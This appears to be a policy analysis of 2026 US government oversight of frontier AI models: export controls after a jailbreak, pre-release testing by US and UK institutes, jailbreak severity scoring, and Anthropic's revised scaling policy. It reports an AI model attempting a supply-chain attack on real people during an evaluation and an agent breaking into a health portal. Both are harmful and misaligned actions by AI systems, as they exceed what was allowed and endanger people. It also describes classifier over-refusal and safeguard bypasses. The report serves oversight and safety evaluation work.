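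Being a customer has some benefits for testing. Analysts who use a model every day notice failures that a benchmark misses, and the NSA's need for Mythos seems to have kept the agency in contact with Anthropic when the rest of the Pentagon was cutting ties. But customers can lose access for reasons unrelated to testing. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House restricted it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An evaluator needs an agreement that survives such decisions, which neither an any-lawful-use contract nor a purchase order provides.

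The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which may matter most to a developer in a dispute with the department. Under the order, Anthropic would give its unreleased models to an agency under Hegseth instead of to the Commerce Department. There is no evidence that the NSA has misused a developer's model. Still, a company's lawyers would want strict terms before sending the agency a list of known weaknesses, and those terms could make the tests less thorough.

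The order is also narrow because only cyber capabilities count towards its threshold. A model that is mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen, deceived its users or resisted being shut down. CAISI can still test for these dangers under its own agreements, but it is the smaller office, and developers with limited time may prioritize the process backed by the White House.

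The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, proposed two changes in October. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

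The assessors would be well placed to catch technical mistakes but would do less about the conflict of interest, because the centres work under Pentagon contracts. If Anthropic complained that the Pentagon was treating its model unfairly, a review by an assessor the Pentagon chose and paid would do little to resolve the complaint. Letting NIST or the Energy Department appoint the assessors would help, since both have access to people with clearances and neither was a party to the contract talks.

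Published criteria for partners seem the better of the two ideas. They would take little effort, reveal nothing about the secret benchmark, and let a hospital or a small bank check whether it qualifies. They would also make favouritism easier to spot. If the developer were suing the Pentagon and officials rejected a partner that plainly met the criteria, they would have to explain why.

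## The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Unlike President Trump's February ban, which limited what federal agencies could use, this order ended public access to the models while it was in force.

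### Release, shutdown and return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and released it to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos fewer safeguards and offered it only to a few Project Glasswing partners, who would use it to defend their own systems.

Before the launch, testers attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers came from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports a claim by a person close to Anthropic that the government also approved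 the release.

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* recounts that officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had gone ahead without waiting for the government to set up its review under Executive Order 14409. The order was a week old and taking part was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule. But according to sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told the company that Fable would be the order's first test case.

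Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and a major investor, raised the alarm after its researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the president's adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", as quoted in ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to pull Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to Politico, as summarised in Understanding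 AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, Amodei defended the safeguards on a call and argued that a narrow bypass was less dangerous than a broad one. An official who had just asked him to withdraw the model could easily have taken that as a refusal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. In it, he required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models they had helped to build. The National Security Agency was also among the affected users, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

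Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day after that. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Although the legal controls had ended, Mythos was still going only to American organisations the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

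### How an export rule stopped Americans using the models

Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which can happen in a conversation, counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but people on temporary work visas are not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, and each mistake could have brought a penalty. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. The shutdown made the order more visible to American voters and businesses.

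Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that precedes an ordinary rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

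Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant.

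Lawyers also doubted that using Fable involves an export. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

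The department could reply that access lets a foreign rival copy the model through distillation, training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

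Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a better argument for the government. Some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. He considered this legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the one behind the supply-chain designation. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and most of Fable's answers are harmless. To justify barring all foreign access, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

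An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any court ruled on them.

### The disputed finding

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

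Sacks described this as a jailbreak that allowed "operability of a cyber weapon", and Fox Business reported that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Anthropic questioned how much the bypass added, and over the following two weeks it gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reports that several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable that other models could not provide.

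Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, but it had some outside support. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter arguing that Anthropic's models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, wrote that "by all accounts" the abilities described in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

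The tests show that weak models can find the vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had described as simple and previously known. They do not show what the same bypass would have achieved against harder targets. Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos. Officials claimed otherwise but do not seem to have published any evidence, so Anthropic has the better case about this finding based on what is public.

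The government could have made a stronger argument from British test results. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The team had extracted malicious answers within hours and, after two more days, sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. These results are more worrying than a few minor vulnerabilities, and they came from testers whom Anthropic had invited. SiliconANGLE wondered whether they had prompted the order, but later reporting suggests that Amazon did.

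Amazon's report also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners. He may simply have wanted to cover both versions of one model. Semafor offers another explanation, that the government was worried Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits a letter about foreign military intelligence much better than a jailbreak does. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a similar single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the issue with it.

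### The new classifier

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier but reaches only this margin doesn't help an attacker much, while more serious jailbreaks unlock at least one harmful behaviour. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the less serious category.

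Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known method, and attackers can try other methods or repeat the same one. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that the output that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice the repeated attempts.

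The new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Security professionals had already complained that Fable refused too much of their defensive work.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. Unless the older model's safeguards also stop the request, the user may still get the same information. The classifier therefore probably did more to end the dispute than to make cyberattacks harder.

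Researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment, but White House officials had reportedly told it that month to pause its public reports, so the lack of one is not evidence against Anthropic's account. The closest thing to an official judgment is a letter of 26 June from Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI. *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos. This is weaker than the praise Anthropic reports, and it depends partly on who the partners are.

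If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its own department had forced a well-protected model off the market. It is unclear whether Lutnick consulted CAISI's evaluators before he sent the first letter. They were the people in his department best able to check Amazon's claim, and they could have quickly compared a few models on a handful of known vulnerabilities.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

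Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed a method, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The method scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two about what the attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. This table's scores for Amazon's finding are estimates based on public accounts.

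| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts well beyond what existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different kinds of attack | Low to moderate, since it revealed several vulnerabilities but led to only one demonstrated exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Moderate, because the technique seems to have been simple but the flaws were minor |
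| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Moderate, because several companies reportedly found a workaround within days and the dispute drew attention to it |

The result depends on how one combines the scores, and Anthropic's outline has no formula for this. A low score for capability gain should pull the total down almost regardless of the other scores, because even an easy, well-known method poses little danger if it only provides what every other model already does. An average would instead put Amazon's finding in the middle.

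Officials might reject the first criterion altogether. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability at all. Anthropic's scale is based on the first approach. The second would restrict far more models, but Hoefer points out that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. This argument is strongest for abilities that are still rare, and according to Anthropic's tests, the abilities in Amazon's report were not rare.

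A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models also has an interest in low scores. CAISI would be a better judge of capability gain, because it already tests several companies' models with their safeguards reduced and could compare them directly. The scale would still need a rule linking scores to consequences, so that developers know in advance which findings could get a model withdrawn.

Without such a rule, the June order gives companies a reason to test less openly. Amazon looked for weaknesses in a partner's model and reported one, as outside testers are supposed to do, and the model was off the market within days. Other developers may become more selective about which outsiders they invite to test their models.

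### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published commitments to the government under four headings. It said they combined existing work with new proposals but did not specify which were which. Its record of testing with the government since 2024 makes it possible to roughly tell them apart.

| Commitment | New or existing | Who could check it | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
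| Earlier access to major new models and their safeguards | Mostly existing, with "expanded" access but no minimum number of days | Government testers | Not publicly confirmed |
| Technical staff to work beside government evaluators | Builds on the daily contact of 2025, but the promise of dedicated staff seems new | Government testers | Not publicly confirmed |
| Rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication | Sharing weaknesses is existing practice, but the advance threat reports seem new | The agencies that receive them, though "quickly" has no deadline | Not publicly confirmed |
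| Computing power and dedicated teams for joint research | Apparently new, with no stated amount | Government researchers | Not publicly confirmed |
| Work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry | Formalises talks with officials that began in the spring | Anyone, once the standard is public | Begun, since Anthropic helped edit the draft testing framework in July |

The promised computing power could matter a great deal to a centre as small as CAISI, but it would also make the centre depend on Anthropic, a company it is meant to examine. A fixed allocation that Anthropic could not reduce after an unwelcome result would lower that risk.

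Anthropic staff working beside the evaluators would save time on technical problems and could fix a weakness while the tests were still running. They could also learn what the government looks for. Anthropic did not say whether its staff would see the test questions or help judge the results.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. CAISI could confirm when it receives a model or whether the promised staff have arrived, but it was publishing little, and its director, Chris Fall, resigned three weeks after the controls ended. Either side could still release simple facts, such as the number of days of access.

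Some of Anthropic's commitments have more force than an ordinary voluntary pledge. In a letter of 30 June seen by the New York Times, Lutnick wrote that the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that he reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The published account of the letter does not mention computing power or staff to work alongside evaluators, so failing to supply them might not count as a breach.

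### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. Before the launch, it had shown the government what its new models could do. Officials asked it to begin with a small group, and OpenAI gave them the participants' names.

The administration gave Anthropic a binding order, backed by a threat of prosecution, three days after a public launch, but it sent OpenAI only a request, before most customers had the product. Delaying a launch is much easier than recalling a model from people who have started to rely on it. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it agreed under some pressure.

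OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the executive order. But it said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

A permanent version would come close to a licensing system, which Section 3 of the executive order does not authorise. A short delay for a few models with unusual abilities is easier to justify because it gives some defenders a head start, but the harm grows the longer other defenders have to wait.

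Despite the dispute, Anthropic also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress set up a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, made a related complaint on LinkedIn, writing that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

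### Whether the contract dispute caused the controls

The suspicion was natural because the same administration had tried to drive Anthropic out of defence work in February, and it reportedly did not plan to put export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth seemed pleased. In a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘Kicked Anthropic out of our building’* (2026), he recalled that his department had expelled the company and wrote, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, could not tell whether he was seeing an attack on Anthropic or an extreme concern for national security.

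Sacks wrote that people who tied the order to "the prior Anthropic issues" were wrong. His denial is weak evidence, since he was unlikely to admit to a grudge. Hegseth's post is not much stronger, because he was using the order to justify an earlier decision and did not claim any part in the order itself.

The government's terms are better evidence of its motive, and they suggest that the controls were not meant to win the contract dispute. Officials could have required Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons before it got its models back, but the reported terms covered jailbreaks, security standards and malicious activity, not military use. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, while Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon. The order also took Mythos away from parts of the NSA, which is hard to explain if the aim was to help the Pentagon.

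The request to OpenAI also counts against the theory that officials acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, yet officials still limited the release of its new model within two weeks. Unlike a grudge, concern about what the newest models could do in cyberattacks explains both interventions.

The dispute may still have made the response harsher. One official told Axios that people had called Anthropic "a bad actor" and that some colleagues who had wanted to give the company another chance now felt betrayed. Officials who already distrusted Amodei would have been less likely to accept his explanation over the phone or to give him a weekend to investigate. The comparison with OpenAI cannot rule this out, because nobody knows whether officials would have sent OpenAI such a letter if it had launched first and then argued about a jailbreak.

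The Commerce Department and the Pentagon afterwards took different positions on Anthropic. On 2 September Lutnick described the company as "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, *Lutnick*, 2026). A day later a senior Pentagon official said the military's blacklist still stood (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

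## The US request to test before the UK

In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI, Britain's testing body, until the US government had tested them. Both companies got the request even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic had refused them. The White House reportedly dropped the request less than three weeks after it became public.

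### The request and the replies

Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge first reported the request on 24 September. Their sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Other outlets repeated the story the next day, including City AM, which described a threat to Britain's early access in Koopman (2026), *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*.

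The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly among the officials who had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. It is unclear whether the office put the request in writing, how long the American tests would take, or what would happen to a company that refused.

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, which fits the official's account only if American testers had access to Astra first.

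OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners.

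Politico concluded that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. That is likely, although the White House had already been controlling access to the Mythos models since June. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners, though an official insisted that taking part was "voluntary". UK AISI may simply have been another partner awaiting approval. Anthropic also had more to lose than OpenAI by refusing, because when Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, he reserved the right to reconsider.

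On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links these models to the request, but it is unclear whether UK AISI tested any of them before release.

The British government avoided a public argument. Its statement called Britain "a world leader in AI security", said that UK AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already acknowledged the loss of Mythos 5.1 in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He pointed out that no organisation outside the United States had the model. This countered the idea that Anthropic had snubbed the institute, but it also supported the British officials who had complained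 to the Financial Times about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

The news was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and had met Trump two days before Politico's report. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

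### What UK AISI tested in 2026

Few exact dates are public because the British government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing, as the AI minister told Parliament in January (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Published results and official statements still show that the government had fairly steady access to models until September.

| Model | When UK AISI had it | Known length or conditions |
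|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, with a newer version by mid-May | At least two rounds of tests, about a month apart |
| Fable 5 | Before the release on 9 June | Brief: the testers described results after a few hours and after two more days |
| Mythos 5 | July | After release, in cyber evaluations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before the rollout began on 3 September | With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
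| Mythos 5.1 | Not before its release on 1 September | None |

The tests of Mythos Preview gave governments an outside check on Anthropic's dramatic claims. UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. In April, Narayan called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and said it was the first to complete one of the ranges, as City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported.

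A month later, a newer version completed that range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, also quotes the institute's revised estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025, the institute had estimated eight months.

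During a UK AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

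This matters for all testing, because a developer might otherwise dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation because the model knew it was in one. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model knew. They published the work on 23 October, three months after the incident, and could not have done it with a few days of access.

### What a later start costs an evaluator

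If the release date is fixed, each day the US tests alone leaves the UK one day less to test before release. The press reports gave no length for the US tests, but 30 days is a reasonable assumption because Executive Order 14409 allows government access for up to that long.

Suppose a model is ready for testing on 4 January 2027 and the developer has announced a public release for 18 February. The developer needs the last week to prepare the launch, so it can't change the safeguards after 11 February.

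| | Both governments start together | The US tests alone for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| American testers start | 4 January | 4 January |
| UK AISI starts | 4 January | 3 February |
| Last day for changes | 11 February | 11 February |
| Public release | 18 February | 18 February |
| Days in which a British finding can change the product | 38 | 8 |

UK AISI loses almost four-fifths of its useful time. If the model had been ready only 37 days before release, UK AISI would have lost all of it. With 90 days, it would have 53 of a possible 83 useful days. The share lost therefore depends mostly on how early the developer finishes the model, and competing companies tend to leave little spare time before release.

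The team testing Fable 5 extracted malicious answers within hours, so eight days is enough to find some problems. But it is too short for work like the three months spent on GPT-5's biological safeguards.

Short tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Mythos solved the second cyber range in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a team with time for only three attempts would see no success about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and might report that the range was still unsolved. With ten attempts, the team would see no success less than 3% of the time. A model may also do worse if each attempt is short. UK AISI's standard comparison let each model use 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, but it has experimented with limits of up to 100 million and expects recent models to do better with more tokens.

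The institute may struggle to make up the time by working harder. It has only about 100 employees, according to The Star, and Koopman reports that several had been signed off work with stress.

One advantage of testing second is that the tester gets a version closer to the one the public will use, which can matter a lot, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. Another is that if American testers have already found the obvious weaknesses, the British can check whether the fixes work. A staged release would also reduce the disadvantage of going second, because the order's 30 days run before the first outside partners get a covered model. If UK AISI started testing at the same time as those partners got access, it could still have weeks before the public release, although the partners would be using a model it had not examined.

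### The American case

Mythos and its successors find flaws in software that the American government uses. An official responsible for that software has good reason to want time to repair it before anyone else, even a close ally, gets the model. UK AISI is also part of a foreign government, and some of its staff come from British intelligence agencies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its work with British national security agencies. Each additional organisation with an unreleased model is another possible target for spies.

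The US government can also argue that it is primarily responsible for these models, because it regulates the companies and other governments will blame it if an American model damages their systems. On 23 September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. The July incident at UK AISI gave American officials another possible reason for caution, but none is known to have cited it, and the developers' own evaluations had gone wrong in similar ways.

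The security argument is a stronger reason to let the United States test a model early than to make Britain wait until the American tests are over. Thirty days would not be enough to patch the flaws that a model like Mythos finds, and American agencies can start patching while British testers are at work. Britain also runs much of the same software. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems, so delaying British tests to protect the United States can leave Britain exposed for longer.

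### The case against

The most serious loss would be an independent check on American testing. By September the White House had reportedly forced out one director of the American centre and told it to pause its public reports. UK AISI answers to a different government and publishes much of its research, which reports major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If American officials softened a finding, a British test of the same model would be one of the few ways to detect it. But UK AISI's independence is limited because companies choose whether to give it access, and the September request showed how easily another government could influence that choice.

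Testing one after the other also wastes effort, because company engineers have to explain the same safeguards and set up access twice. The threshold in the American order covers only cyber capabilities, while UK AISI tests several security-critical areas, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has checked whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons. British biology tests would therefore have to wait for American cyber tests to finish. The two governments could avoid this by letting the American testers go first on cyber while the British start on biology.

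Allies also find it harder to rely on access that the US can withdraw through an unpublished request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* raised the problem of credibility after the June export controls. In August, U.S. senators used the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to ask the administration to explain within 30 days what public process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models. They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving incentives to use trusted American models. The request to hold models back from Britain became public in September, with no published standard.

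### Joint testing and the October reversal

Joint testing is a better arrangement because neither institute has to wait, and each can check the other's results while the developer can still act on them. The US and UK institutes had already been testing unreleased American models together since 2024, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

It is unclear how much of this cooperation continues for unreleased American models. CAISI's 2024 agreements provided for work with the British institute, but the renegotiated terms are not public. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that the evaluators still work together, but Kimi K3 is an open Chinese model, so they did not need an American company's permission to test it.

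In May 2026, UK AISI also announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Those findings would help Australia even if it had no early access of its own. But Britain can share only what it has learned, so restricting UK AISI could also delay warnings to countries that the White House never mentioned.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

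Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He did not announce a minimum testing period, and it is unclear whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Narayan would use the same speech to argue that Britain needed to develop more of its own technology. Asked how long the access would last, he told Bloomberg he was confident about the latest generation of models. He was more careful about the future, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted him as saying that a country that depends on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed about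 the permanence of any outcome".

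## Safety commitments made under pressure

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Seven months later, while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic, Amodei and leaders of five other companies joined President Trump in signing a White House accord on safety controls.

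### The promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The original 2023 version set stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its safety procedures. The 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which did not depend on what competitors did.

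Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which currently means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
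- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are as good.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if even one careless competitor is close. If it finished a highly capable model but could not yet protect it from theft by a foreign intelligence service, the 2024 policy would have required it to stop until its security improved. Version 3.0 of the policy would let it continue if a less careful competitor were three months behind. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

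In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing its competitors, it must explain the comparison, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. When a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. These rules could reveal that Anthropic went ahead despite a serious risk, but they would not require it to stop.

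### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would determine how fast the technology develops, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

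Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. That same day, Hegseth was threatening to cut Anthropic off from much of that community.

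Critics saw a broken promise, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of deception. But the pledge protected the public much less than it appeared to, because it gave way to competition. Competition was always going to be the main temptation to break it, as it was when Google dropped its exclusion of weapons work.

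### Whether the Pentagon influenced the revision

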